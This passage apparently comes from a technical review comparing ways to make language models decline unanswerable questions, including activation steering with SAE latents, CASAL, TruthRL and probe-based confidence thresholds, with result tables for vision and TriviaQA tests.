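| Fixed bonus for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Steering without an SAE | 33.1% | 45.2% |
| Steering with SAE latents | 31.5% | 50.3% |

With the prompt, the model abstains on almost every question. The fixed bonus is a useful comparison for steering because it changes only the final score of one option. Steering with SAE latents loses about the same number of right answers as the bonus, but declines 7 more unanswerable questions in every 100. Steering therefore does more than make the model favour the "Unanswerable" option. However, steering without an SAE gives similar results, keeping slightly more right answers and declining slightly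 fewer unanswerable questions.

On a second test, the model had to answer one version of a question and decline an unanswerable version. When the unanswerable question didn't fit the image, steering raised the share of pairs handled correctly from 53.4% to 57.6%, more than any other method. When the question fit the image but the right option was missing, steering reached only 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for withholding low-probability answers. The researchers suggest that their latents mainly detect mismatches between image and question. There is no such mismatch when a photograph shows a dog and "dog" is missing from the options.

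A similar edit worked well on maths problems in a small text model, Qwen3.5-2B. It raised abstention on unanswerable problems from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable ones fell only from 71.3% to 69.2%. It did not improve the overall balance between the two on questions that require combining several pieces of evidence.

### Withholding answers from outside the model

Editing internal states may be unnecessary to get these benefits. Zhang and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to train a model only to answer more accurately, rewarding it for right answers. They then withhold any answer whose confidence score, which is computed separately, falls below a chosen threshold. One version of the score comes from a probe that reads the model's activations without changing them.

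They compared this approach with TruthRL, which trains the model itself to abstain. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. For a fair comparison, they set the threshold so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, c. They then split the error rate among those answers into three parts:

r(c) = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) G_dis

The starting model's error rate is r₀. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrects, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of withheld questions that the starting model would have got wrong. A method can therefore lower the error rate by correcting more answers than it spoils or by withholding answers that are more likely to be wrong.

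The table converts the published rates for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA into outcomes per 100 questions.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, probe withholds | 55.8 | 16.9 | 27.3 |
| Accuracy training, probe withholds | 59.9 | 12.8 | 27.3 |
| TruthRL | 60.9 | 11.8 | 27.3 |

Accuracy training removes about 4 wrong answers without more abstentions. TruthRL does slightly better here, but accuracy training with a probe had a lower error rate in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. Learning to abstain also gave TruthRL almost no advantage in choosing which questions to decline. On average, the starting model would have got 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined wrong, compared with 84.6% of those chosen by disagreement among sampled answers.

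Zhang and colleagues did not test CASAL, which might do better than TruthRL. A direct comparison would use an external probe on the same layer-16 activations to withhold as many answers as CASAL does. If the error rates were similar, the main benefit of training the steering into the weights would be convenience.

CASAL adds no computation at run time, needs as few as 640 training questions to match rivals trained on 12,800, and usually trains in 2 to 5 minutes on one high-end GPU. Its claimed thirtyfold saving in computation excludes sampling ten answers to each question to produce the training labels, although the rival methods in that study needed those labels too. An external probe also takes little computation to run, and the gated edit in *Dr. No* added only 1% to response time.

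An external score is much easier to adjust than abstention learned in training. With a probe, a developer can set a strict threshold for medical questions and a looser one for a quiz, using the same model. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining, but the share of questions it answered varied by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings. CASAL fixes the steering strength during training, so changing how readily the model abstains would normally mean training the layer again.
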